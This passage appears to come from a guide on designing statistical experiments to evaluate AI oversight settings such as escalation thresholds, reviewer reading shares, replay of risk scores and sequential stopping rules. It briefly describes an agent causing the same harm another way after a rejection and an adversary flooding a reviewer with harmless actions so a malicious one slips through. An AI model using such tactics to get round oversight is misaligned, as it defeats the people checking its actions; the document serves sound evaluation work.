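Screening relies on effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the candidates have much effect. This assumption is reasonable for a long list of speculative changes, such as eleven ways of rewording an agent's instructions, but less so for the company's four settings, because the company chose each one for its likely effect on harm.

In Sengupta's study, one run of each of the 16 combinations gave only as many results as there were effects to estimate, which left no way to measure the noise separately. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats the spread of the estimates as noise. Because many of the effects were real, this gave a noise estimate about six times as large as the one later obtained from repeated runs. Only three effects were distinguishable from zero under Lenth's method, compared with four of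 the five main effects and six of the ten interactions when the repeated runs were used, although each estimate also included any effect confounded with it. The company avoids this problem by running each configuration 60 times, which lets it measure the noise directly.

Which few settings matter can also depend on the type of task. When Ho and colleagues tested their agent on OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator, the final check raised the score by 0.168 and the other three additions changed it by 0.007 or less. On the easier geology tasks, only retrieval had a sizeable effect. An evaluator who screened settings on one type of task and dropped those with little effect could lose a setting that matters for another.

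### Forbidden combinations

Some combinations may be impossible or too dangerous to run. Suppose the company's reviewers don't have time to read every escalated action under the strict threshold. This rules out four of the sixteen configurations. Analysing the remaining twelve as before would attribute part of the effect of C to A, because the strict threshold would always come with the lower reading share.

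A simple solution is to merge A and C into one setting with three levels: lenient with a quarter read, lenient with all read, and strict with a quarter read. Crossing this setting with B and D gives a balanced design of twelve configurations with 80 runs each. The evaluator can compare the two thresholds when the person reads a quarter, and the two reading shares when the threshold is lenient. No analysis can recover the interaction between A and C, because it depends on the strict threshold with all read, which the company never runs.

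With more settings or more complicated restrictions, software can search the permitted configurations for a set that estimates the planned effects precisely. D-efficiency, a common measure of the result, compares a design's overall precision with that of a reference design. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes an unbalanced experiment on systems that look up documents before answering, with eight settings, most of which had several levels. The researchers ran 167 configurations, and the design's D-efficiency for main effects was 99.3% relative to the matching 179-configuration plan. All 28 two-way interactions were estimable, meaning that the design could separate each one from the other effects. However, some combinations of levels had only one configuration and others had seven, so some estimates were much less precise than others.

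Another restriction limits how many components can be active at once. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, studied designs in which every configuration has the same number of active components. In their example, each prompt contained exactly three of 15 instructions that might help Llama 3.1 8B with school mathematics problems. There are 455 such prompts, and each design tested 21 of them on the same 200 problems. They choose prompts so that all instructions appear about equally often, and so do all pairs of instructions, as far as the numbers allow.

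The experiment found large harmful effects but not small helpful ones. With all three versions of the design that they had tuned with a pilot, Xie and colleagues identified two instructions as harmful, one to define variables and set up equations and the other to organise the information in a table. They then tested the three apparently worst instructions from each design on new problems. For eight of nine designs, these lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The three apparently best instructions raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and a design chosen at random did about as well as one of the tuned versions. The model solved about 83% of the problems without the instructions, which left little room for improvement.

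In a design of this kind, each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The experiment provides no direct evidence on how the instructions in the other 42 or more pairs behave together. Also, because every prompt has exactly three instructions, the design can show that one instruction is better than another, but not whether three instructions are better than none or than four. An evaluator would need to run extra configurations to find out. For an oversight sweep with a limit on active checks, these should include one with every optional check switched off, if it is safe to run.

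### Blocks, sessions and settings that are costly to change

Blocking the sweep by day, as described earlier, requires running every configuration each day. When a day is too short for all sixteen, the evaluator can run the eight with ABCD = +1 on one day and the eight with ABCD = −1 on the next. Any difference between the days is confounded only with the four-way interaction, which is usually the least interesting effect. The first day's eight configurations are the half fraction described above.

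Blocking assumes that the settings have roughly the same effects in every block. If that is doubtful, the evaluator should analyse the blocks separately. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) does this in an experiment on how much effort two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, put into a task. Effort levels are not comparable across agents, so the study divides its runs into eight groups by agent, task and measure of success, and compares effort levels within each group. The experiment did not repeat any runs, so it could not separate run-to-run noise from the most complicated interactions.

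Tasks can act as blocks too. If the two runs of each task use opposite levels of all four settings, for instance (+1, −1, −1, +1) and then (−1, +1, +1, −1), the difference between those runs helps estimate all four main effects. This pairing doesn't help with two-way interactions. Reversing both A and C leaves their product unchanged, so the AC interaction has to be estimated by comparing different tasks.

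Shuffling the runs individually causes a more serious problem for the person who reviews escalated actions, because it mixes lenient and strict runs throughout the day. If reviewers tire as prompts accumulate, someone who had just handled twenty escalations from strict runs would still be tired when a lenient run came next. Every configuration would face about the same fatigue, and the strict threshold would look safer than it would be in a company that used it all day. The test of whether A depends on C would then miss the effect of fatigue, which is the reason the evaluator included the test.

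The evaluator therefore keeps A and C fixed for a whole review session and varies only B and D within it. This is a split-plot design, named after farming experiments in which some treatments, such as irrigation, covered a whole field while others varied between plots within it. NIST's *Process Improvement* lists the general problem as restricted randomisation. The problem also arises when a setting is hard to change, for instance if reviewers need new training whenever the reading share changes.

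The company divides its 960 runs into 24 sessions of 40, with six sessions for each of the four combinations of A and C. Each session contains ten runs of each of the four combinations of B and D, in shuffled order, so every configuration gets 60 runs. The two runs of each task are in different sessions.

Comparisons between levels of A or C are now comparisons between sessions, so they include any differences between reviewers or times of day. Suppose these differences make the harm rate vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The power to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, before correcting for several tests, stays at about 94% for B and D but drops to about 85% for A and C. Analysing the data as 960 separately shuffled runs would overstate the precision for A and C. The loss of power would be far worse with only four long sessions, one for each combination of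 A and C, because the evaluator could not distinguish the interaction between A and C from an ordinary difference between sessions.

The smallest detectable interaction between A and C rises from about 9.5 points to about 12, partly because of the sessions and partly because of how the tasks are paired. The evaluator accepts this because a more precise test on individually shuffled runs would not measure the effect of a full day's reviewing. The plan had specified shuffling the full list of runs, so the evaluator gives the colleague a dated amendment before the sweep starts. Under the amendment, the software shuffles the order of the sessions and then the runs within each one.

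## Finding the best level of a threshold or budget

The company's sweep compares alert thresholds of 50 and 80, but the best value could lie between them or below both. The same problem arises with any numerical setting, such as the share of escalated actions that a person reads or the number of steps the agent may take. Measuring ten values with new runs would be expensive, so the evaluator should first find out how much they can learn from the existing runs.

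### Replaying saved scores

An evaluator who has saved the gate's risk scores can calculate the false alarm rate at any threshold without running the agent again, by checking which recorded actions that threshold would have escalated. Turan used this kind of replay to test a gate at many thresholds on the same 125 coding actions. Those actions were separate examples rather than steps in a run, so no agent could react to a block.

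In a real run, the agent reacts to interventions, but a recording can't show how it would have reacted to one that didn't happen. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, formally model an agent and its human overseer. In their model, the next state depends on the action the system executes, which may be the agent's proposal, a substitute or a shutdown. A recording made under a lenient threshold contains only what followed the agent's proposal.

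Suppose 10 of 100 runs at a threshold of 80 are harmful, and in 6 of those the harmful action scored between 50 and 79. A replay at 50 would count all 6 as prevented and give a harm rate of 4%. But in real runs at 50, the person might approve 2 of the 6 actions by mistake. After one of the 4 rejections, the agent might cause the same harm another way, such as by overwriting a branch it was not allowed to delete. The harm rate would then be 7%.

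Replaying from a strict threshold to a lenient one works better. If the reviewer approved an action that scored 60, it would also have gone ahead at a threshold of 80. If the reviewer rejected a harmful action with that score, it would have caused harm at 80. The outcome is unknown only for runs in which the reviewer rejected a harmless action before any harm occurred. Counting these runs first as harmless and then as harmful gives a range for the harm rate. The method assumes that the reviewer would have made the same decisions with fewer actions to review.

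The other settings differ in how much we can learn about them from replay. Rescoring saved actions with the large checking model (B) gives its false alarm rate but not its full effect on harm. Changing the reading share (C) requires people to review the actions again. The written caution (D) can change what the agent does from the first step, so testing it requires new runs. A limit on steps is the easiest to replay if the agent doesn't know the limit, because the first 50 steps of a long run are then exactly what a 50-step limit would have produced.

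Rates replayed from the same data are also strongly correlated. Suppose that, of 200 harmless actions from separate runs, a threshold of 50 escalates 40 and a threshold of 55 escalates 36 of those 40. The false alarm rates are *p*₁ = 20% and *p*₂ = 18%, and the correlation between them is

√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂))) = 0.94.

Each rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, but their difference has a standard error of only 1 point, so replay is good for comparing thresholds. However, if the 200 actions happen to look riskier than usual, the rates at all thresholds will be too high. A curve through 30 thresholds is still based on only 200 actions, even if it looks smooth.

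### Fitting a curve to new runs

When a change in level needs new runs, the evaluator can measure a few levels and fit a smooth equation through the results, which statisticians call a response surface. The usual choice for one setting is a quadratic,

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*x*²,

where *y* is the harm rate and *x* is the level of the setting. Its slope is *b*₁ + 2*b*₂*x*, so the curve turns at *x* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂), called the stationary point. If *b*₂ is positive, this is the level with the lowest fitted harm rate.

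With two settings, the equation has a squared term for each and a term for their interaction:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₁*x*₁² + *b*₂₂*x*₂² + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂.

The stationary point is where the slopes in both directions are zero. NIST's *Single response* works through a chemical process in which the yield depends on temperature (*x*₁) and time (*x*₂), both in coded units. The fitted equation is

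*y* = 72.0 − 11.78*x*₁ + 0.74*x*₂ − 7.25*x*₁² − 7.55*x*₂² − 4.85*x*₁*x*₂.

Setting both slopes to zero gives *x*₁ = −0.93 and *x*₂ = 0.35, or about 162°C and 367 minutes. The predicted yield there was 77.6%, and a confirmation run gave 76.5%.

The stationary point in that example is a maximum, but a stationary point can also be a minimum or a saddle, where *y* rises in one direction and falls in another. For two settings, it is a minimum only if *b*₁₁ is positive and 4*b*₁₁*b*₂₂ is greater than *b*₁₂². Since the coefficients are estimates, the data may not be enough to determine which type it is, as *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology* (2007) points out. The surface can also have a long, nearly flat valley. For example, a strict threshold with little reading might lead to about as much harm as a lenient threshold with thorough reading.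 The evaluator could then choose the cheapest combination along the valley.

### Where to place the levels

A two-level design can't reveal a curve, because a straight line fits any two points. The simplest addition that can detect one is a centre point, with every numerical setting at its middle level. If the average harm rate at the corners of the design differs from the rate at the centre by more than noise can explain, at least one setting has a curved effect. The centre point can't show which one, according to the documentation for the statistics package JMP. Settings B and D have no middle level, so the company would have to run a centre point for A and C at each of the four combinations of B and D.

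A central composite design can separate the curves. It keeps the corners and the centre and adds two "star" points for each setting, one low and one high, with the other settings at their middle levels. For two settings, the star points are usually 1.414 coded units from the centre, which makes the precision of the fitted surface depend only on the distance from the centre.

That distance would not work for the company. The reading share runs from 25% to 100%, so a star point 1.414 units above the centre would require the person to read 116% of the escalated actions. The company could instead use a face-centred design, which puts the star points at the existing limits and needs only three levels. NIST warns that this design estimates curvature less precisely.

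A Box–Behnken design handles three or more settings and tests the centre of the design and the middle of each edge, but no corners. Leaving out the corners is useful when the most permissive combination is too dangerous to test. For three settings, the design takes 15 runs with repeats of the centre, compared with 20 for a central composite design, but this saving disappears with four or more settings. These counts suit a factory that measures yield precisely, but an evaluator who counts harmful runs needs a hundred or more runs at each point.

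The lack-of-fit test checks whether the equation has the right shape. It compares how far the measured averages fall from the fitted surface with how much repeats of the same configuration vary. In the chemical example, the mean square was 20.0 for the quadratic's lack of fit and 43.3 for the repeats. The ratio is 0.46 and the p-value is 0.73, so there was no sign of misfit.

However, passing the test is weak evidence. A model with no curvature also passed (p = 0.14), even though the quadratic terms were significant (p = 0.013). The noise estimate in the test came from only five repeats at the centre.

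### An optimum that is almost undetermined

The following example is invented. The company spends $5,000 on 200 runs at each of five alert thresholds, with the other settings at their starting levels. As in the main sweep, it keeps the threshold fixed for a whole review session. The evaluator codes the threshold as *x* = (threshold − 50)/15.

| Threshold | *x* | Harmful runs out of 200 | Measured harm rate | Fitted harm rate |
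|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 9 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 35 | −1 | 6 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 0 | 7 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 1 | 12 | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 80 | 2 | 20 | 10.0% | 10.1% |

The fitted equation, in percentage points, is *y* = 3.54 + 1.40*x* + 0.93*x*², with standard errors of 0.56 for the *x* coefficient and 0.44 for the *x*² coefficient. The quadratic term is significant (p = 0.03), and the curve passes very close to all five measurements. The stationary point is at *x* = −1.40/(2 × 0.93) = −0.75, which corresponds to a threshold of about 39. An evaluator could easily report that 39 is the safest threshold.

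A Fieller interval shows how uncertain that number is. It contains every threshold at which the slope of the curve is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, where the standard error accounts for the covariance between *b*₁ and *b*₂ (0.057 here). The 95% interval runs from −77 to 47. Risk scores start at 0, so the data are compatible with any optimum from 0, where the gate escalates everything, to 47.

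The interval is wide because the fitted harm rate varies only from 3.0% to 4.5% between thresholds of 20 and 50. A test of whether the three lowest thresholds have different harm rates gives a p-value of 0.72, so a curve that is flat up to 50 and then rises would also fit well.

When the curve is this flat, the evaluator can give more weight to the other outcomes. A threshold of 50 escalates fewer actions than 20 or 35, so the agent will probably complete more tasks. The evaluator still can't say that a threshold of 50 meets the 5% safety limit, because the Wilson interval for its 7 harms in 200 runs extends to 7.0%. The evaluator also can't conclude that 20 and 50 are equally safe, because the interval for their difference extends beyond the company's 3-point margin.

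### Bayesian optimisation

The five thresholds above each received 200 runs, even 80, which turned out to be clearly worse. Bayesian optimisation instead uses the results so far to decide which level to run next. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a model that treats the outcomes at all levels as jointly normal, with a correlation that weakens as levels get further apart. A run at a threshold of 50 therefore provides a lot of information about 55 and little about 90. The model gives a predicted outcome and a standard deviation for every level, including untested ones.

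An acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice of what to test. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the company wants a high completion rate, and a candidate has prediction *μ* and standard deviation *σ* against a current best of *f*, then

expected improvement = *σ*(*z*Φ(*z*) + *φ*(*z*)), where *z* = (*μ* − *f*)/*σ*.

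Here *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under it to the left of *z*. To include a safety limit, the method multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets the limit.

Suppose the best configuration known to meet the 5% limit completes 80% of tasks. Configuration P has a predicted completion rate of 81%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 98% chance of meeting the limit. Configuration Q has a predicted rate of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a 69% chance of meeting the limit. The expected improvement, multiplied by the chance of meeting the limit, is 1.06 points for P and 1.38 for Q. The method therefore tests Q, whose true completion rate could be much higher than predicted, even though Q has a 31% chance of exceeding the limit. Taking that risk is acceptable in a test environment but not with real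 users.

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows *f*, the true outcome of the best configuration so far, and which configurations meet the limit. With noisy runs, they know neither. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that the common shortcut of using the model's best predicted value for *f* often led to testing similar points repeatedly and exploring too little. Their method generates many sets of true outcomes that are plausible given the data, calculates the expected improvement for each set, and averages the results. It can also choose several configurations to run at the same time. They used it at Facebook to tune a ranking system and server compiler settings. Their model assumes normally distributed noise, which poorly describes results such as no harms in 20 runs.

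One rule that Letham and colleagues tested for making the final choice after a search is to take the configuration with the best predicted outcome among those with a high enough probability, such as 95%, of meeting the limit. They also note that teams often prefer to choose by hand when the choice has lasting effects.

Some newer systems let a language model direct the search. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Sara that can change the search range, switch acquisition functions, or turn an objective into a constraint partway through. Sara performed as well as the best standard methods when it had no prior knowledge, and better when it had useful background in plain language. An evaluator of safety settings should not let such an agent alter the safety limit, because that would reopen a decision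 the company made before seeing the data.

The data from any such search are also a poor basis for estimating harm rates or effects, because the number of runs at each level depends on luck. Suppose two thresholds both have a true harm rate of 10%. The search runs each 20 times, then gives 20 more runs to the one with fewer harms. On average, the measured rate will be 8.2% for the threshold with the extra runs and 13.7% for the other, which gets no further runs that could bring its rate back towards 10%. The measured rates therefore differ by 5.5 points on average, even though the true rates are equal. A Gaussian process would pull the two estimates together, but how far depends on its assumptions.

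The company has only two numerical settings, so a fixed design is probably enough. Bayesian optimisation becomes more attractive with five or ten settings, provided the evaluator remeasures the chosen configuration with fresh runs.

### Testing for a middle optimum

A claim that harm is lowest at a middle level of oversight needs stronger evidence than a significant quadratic term. That term shows only that the effect is curved, so harm could still fall and then level off as oversight increases, without rising again.

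Suppose the true harm rates are 20%, 10%, 6%, 5% and 5% when the person reads none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the escalated actions. More reading never increases harm, but the best-fitting quadratic reaches its minimum at a reading share of 77% and then rises by 1.4 points by 100%. This happens because the quadratic has to curve upward to fit the steep fall at low shares, and a quadratic that curves upward can't level off after its minimum.

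In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found the same problem in a published study of AI use and creativity. Workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7, and supervisors rated the workers' creativity, giving 188 pairs. The quadratic term was significant, and the study concluded that moderate use was best. But 38% of the workers had AI-use scores from 1 up to 2, where creativity rose steeply with use, and fewer than 10% had scores from 6 to 7, where it supposedly fell. When Simonsohn left out the workers with the lowest AI-use scores, the downturn disappeared.

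Lind and Mehlum (2007) proposed a stricter test in *With or Without U?*. A U-shape must slope down at the low end of the tested range and up at the high end, so the evaluator requires the slope, *b*₁ + 2*b*₂*x*, to be significant in a one-sided test at each end. The p-value for the U-shape is the larger of the two. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% Fieller interval for the optimum lies entirely within the tested range.

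In the example with five thresholds, the slope at 80 is 5.1 points per step, with a standard error of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.005. The slope at 20 is −2.3, with a standard error of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.09. The 90% interval for the optimum runs from 4 to 46, so it extends below the lowest threshold tested. The U-shape is not statistically significant, even though the quadratic term is.

Lind and Mehlum applied their test to data on income and inequality from 29 countries. Both coefficients had *t*-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) of almost 3, but the slope at the high-income end had a *t*-value of only 1.85. The inverted U was still significant (*p* = 0.03), but much less convincing than it looked from the coefficients. If the sample is large, the test also works with logistic regression, which suits outcomes that are either harmful or harmless.

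The Lind–Mehlum test assumes that the true curve is a quadratic, or whatever shape the evaluator fitted. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) argues that researchers can rarely justify this assumption, and shows by simulation that such tests often find a U-shape in a curve that only flattens. In the reading-share example, with 1,000 runs at each share, the test would typically give a p-value of about 0.0004 for an upturn that doesn't exist. The lack-of-fit test would miss the problem more than half the time.

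Simonsohn's alternative fits one straight line to the low levels and another to the high levels. It finds a U-shape only if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. The R function *twolines* first fits a flexible curve to find the most extreme point, then moves the breakpoint to give more data to the line with the weaker evidence. After a reader found a case where the original version gave false positives about 20% of the time, Simonsohn recommended robust standard errors, which allow the noise to differ between levels. Harm rates need this correction because their noise depends on the rate. In the study of AI use and creativity, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

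The evaluator could fit one line to the results at thresholds of 20 and 35 and another to those at 50, 65 and 80. The second line rises clearly, but the first falls by 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9 (p = 0.43). If the true rates at 20 and 35 were 4.5% and 3.0%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 2,500 runs at each threshold, or $25,000 in total. Testing a threshold of 0 might be cheaper, because any harm from overloading the reviewer should be greatest there.

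### A best escalation rate that follows from assumed fatigue

The simulation of a tiring reviewer in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, mentioned earlier, also produced a middle optimum. The 125 actions comprised 42 that Turan labelled safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the gate should block, so 83 counted as dangerous. Turan replayed the saved risk scores at different thresholds and simulated the person who reviewed the escalated actions. The probability that this reviewer judged an action correctly was

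*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, is 60% reliable by the 45th, and is 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions get through if the gate does not escalate them or if the reviewer approves them by mistake.

| Capacity (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
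|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, the best rate is between 64% and 72%. But Turan says that the U-shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, escalating a dangerous action would always give some chance of stopping it, so escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. Turan's separate cost analysis uses the same scores, but treats review as perfect and a missed dangerous action as far worse than a false alarm. It reaches nearly the same conclusion, and with the smaller scoring model, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate everything.

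The figures for full escalation barely depend on the gate. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the 125 reviews, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 will let 52% of them through according to the formula alone. Turan's 57% is somewhat higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue.

How fast reliability declines also matters. Turan's results imply that escalating 80 actions (64%) would include about 74 of the 83 dangerous ones, again assuming an even spread. If reliability fell by 0.2 percentage points per review instead of 2, escalating 64% would let about 14% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating everything would let through only about 8%. The recommendation would therefore reverse, even with the same gate and scores.

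Turan's simulated attack is a plausible risk, but its success rates also reflect the assumed curve. In the simulation, an adversary hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. A gate that escalates 88% of harmless actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. This follows from the formula, since 88% of 50 is 44, which makes the malicious action the 45th review. A gate that escalates 26% lets none through until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

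Turan had other reasons for caution, since one person labelled the actions and three simulated reviewers, played by a language model, agreed only moderately about which were risky. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, described earlier, missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They missed more later on, which supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, but not the shape of the assumed curve.

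A human study would have to measure how often reviewers stop dangerous actions after different numbers of reviews. The researchers should place dangerous actions at random in the queue, so that difficulty doesn't depend on position. They should also keep dangerous actions rare, because reviewers who see mostly dangerous actions will probably stay more alert than those who see mostly harmless ones. The best threshold could also depend on other quantities, such as how quickly reviewers recover after a break and how often they reject harmless actions. If reviewers recover fully after a short break, scheduling breaks might work better than raising the threshold.

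Such a study would need many reviewers. Detecting a fall in reliability from 90% to 80% between early and late reviews takes about 197 dangerous actions in each period, and more if each person reviews several, because reviewers differ in reliability. To find the best threshold for a working agent, researchers would also have to let the agent continue after each rejection, because it may soon try again.

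## Stopping early and dropping weak configurations

The designs so far fix the number of runs in advance, so the company pays $5 for every run even if the answer is obvious halfway through. Stopping early, or moving runs from weak configurations to promising ones, can save money. But both change the probabilities behind ordinary p-values and intervals, so the evaluator needs methods that account for those changes.

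### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the strict and lenient thresholds are equally harmful. The evaluator plans 432 runs of each, tests the difference after each 20% of the runs, and stops as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05. Each test is another chance for noise to produce a p-value that low. For normally distributed outcomes, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall false positive rate as 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. An evaluator who could keep testing forever would be certain to find an effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports rates above 8% with two tests and 11% with four.

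### Group-sequential boundaries

A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and makes each test stricter, so that the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold at every look, about 0.016 for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to the usual 0.05. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes this version as perhaps the most intuitive, because early results are the least stable.

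The table applies both to the comparison of thresholds, with 80% power to tell 10% from 5%.

| Design | p-value needed at each of the five looks | Runs if it never stops early | Average runs if the strict threshold halves harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 0.05, at the end only | 864 | 864 |
| Pocock | 0.016 each time | 1,062 | about 690 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023, 0.041 | 888 | about 710 |

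Without an early stop, Pocock's design costs $990 extra and O'Brien–Fleming's costs $120 extra. The average savings are similar here, so O'Brien–Fleming is the better choice unless the evaluator expects a very large effect.

These designs stop early only when they find a difference. Many oversight settings will have little effect, so the evaluator may save more with a futility rule, which stops when a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues give a 10% to 20% chance of a significant final result as a typical cut-off. A futility rule does not raise the false positive rate, but it reduces power somewhat.

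Whether the evaluator may overrule a futility stop depends on the design. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for product experiments at Meta that keeps the ordinary threshold at the final test. Its futility stops partly offset the false positives added by the extra looks, so a team that ignores one and carries on loses control of the false positive rate. On about 2,000 past experiments, the design reduced the average duration from 14 days to 8, although an experiment that never crossed a boundary would take 17.

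### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets an evaluator stop after any run. It compares two specific harm rates. Suppose the evaluator is checking a configuration against the 5% safety limit and hopes to approve configurations with a harm rate of 2%. After each run, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far if the rate is 2% by their probability if it is 5%. This ratio starts at 1. A harmless run multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.032, and a harmful run multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

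If *α* is the accepted risk of approving a configuration at 5%, and *β* the accepted risk of rejecting one at 2%, the boundaries are

approve at (1 − *β*)/*α*, reject at *β*/(1 − *α*).

With *α* = 5% and *β* = 20%, these thresholds are 16 and 0.21. Ninety harmless runs in a row lead to approval, and two harmful runs among the first ten lead to rejection. The test takes about 170 runs on average if the true rate is 2% and about 100 if it is 5%, compared with 240 for the company's fixed test.

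The disadvantage of Wald's test is that it has no maximum number of runs. With independent runs it is certain to end, and at a true rate of 3.3% it takes about 185 runs on average, but a single test can go well past 240. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem by saying that the test is bound to continue forever if the true rate lies between the two rates.

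Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, therefore cap the sample size somewhat above that of a fixed-sample test, using simulation to choose a cap that recovers most of the lost power. In product experiments at the software company Atlassian, their version saved a median of 45.5% of the planned sample. More than three-quarters of the decisions came from crossing the futility boundary.

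### E-values and confidence sequences

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the configuration's harm rate is 5% or more, and the bettor starts with $1 of imaginary money.

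The multipliers from Wald's test make a suitable bet. At a harm rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so the game is fair, and at higher rates the bettor loses on average. In either case, the bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and conclude that the harm rate is below 5% once the money reaches $20. For a general error rate *α*, the target is 1/*α*, as Brannath and Fischer explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026).

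Suppose the first 40 runs are harmless. The bettor then has 1.0316⁴⁰ = $3.47. Run 41 is harmful, which leaves $3.47 × 0.4 = $1.39. The bettor needs another 86 harmless runs to reach $20. The total is 127 runs, which cost $635 in real money.

The evaluator can stop for any reason, such as running out of money, and resume later by continuing to multiply. This flexibility requires more runs. The table shows how many it takes to conclude that the rate is below 5%.

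| Harmful runs | Fixed test, with this number allowed in advance | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 97 |
| 1 | 93 | 127 |
| 2 | 124 | 158 |
| 3 | 153 | 188 |

Six harms in 240 runs would pass the company's fixed test but give an e-value of only 5.9. A bolder bet that the harm rate is zero would reach $20 after 59 harmless runs, as quickly as the fixed test, but a single harm would permanently reduce the bettor's money to zero.

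The same betting method gives a series of intervals, called a confidence sequence. The evaluator bets against every possible harm rate at once and, at each look, keeps the rates whose bets have not yet grown to $20. There is a 95% chance that all the resulting intervals contain the true rate, however often the evaluator looks. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For 5 harms in 50 runs, one common version, which spreads its bets evenly over all rates, gives an interval from 1.6% to 28.8%, compared with 4.3% to 21.4% for the Wilson interval.

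These methods suit an evaluator who doesn't know when the work will end. With a firm deadline, they reserve part of their error allowance for interim analyses that will never happen, so a group-sequential design has more power. Repeated runs of one task also break the guarantee, because a harmful run makes another on the same task more likely. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) addresses this by betting on independent blocks, which here means placing one bet per task.

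### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses sequential testing to check whether a change has made an agent worse. An agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200. This is also a sensible way to report safety tests, because it prevents a small sample from being taken as evidence that an agent is safe.

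AgentAssay uses Wald's test to save runs. In an experiment with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, the test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100. However, every run succeeded, so the ratio changed by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at run 22. The tasks were also short, and even the most expensive model cost about a third of a cent per run.

The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails, at about half instead of 78% for an agent with a true success rate of 90%. Bhardwaj calculates that a test of a 90% success rate against 80% takes about 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90%, and 34 if it is 80%. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, since the paper's formula gives about 54.

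AgentAssay also reports a saving of 100% from analysing stored records instead of running the agent. Those records can't show how a new configuration behaves, and Bhardwaj notes that detecting a regression requires new runs. Another feature compares patterns of behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses, and flagged changes 86% of the time. But the agent's success rate never fell in the experiment, and tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so nobody yet knows how well AgentAssay detects an agent that has become worse.

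### Successive halving

With sixteen configurations, the evaluator can also save runs by dropping the weak ones. Successive halving divides the runs equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining configurations after each round. The company's 960 runs would make four rounds of 240.

| Round | Configurations left | New runs of each | Total runs of each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
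| 2 | 8 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 105 |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 225 |

After each round, the evaluator ranks the remaining configurations by their total harms and breaks ties at random. The last two configurations get 225 runs each, compared with 60 in the fixed sweep.

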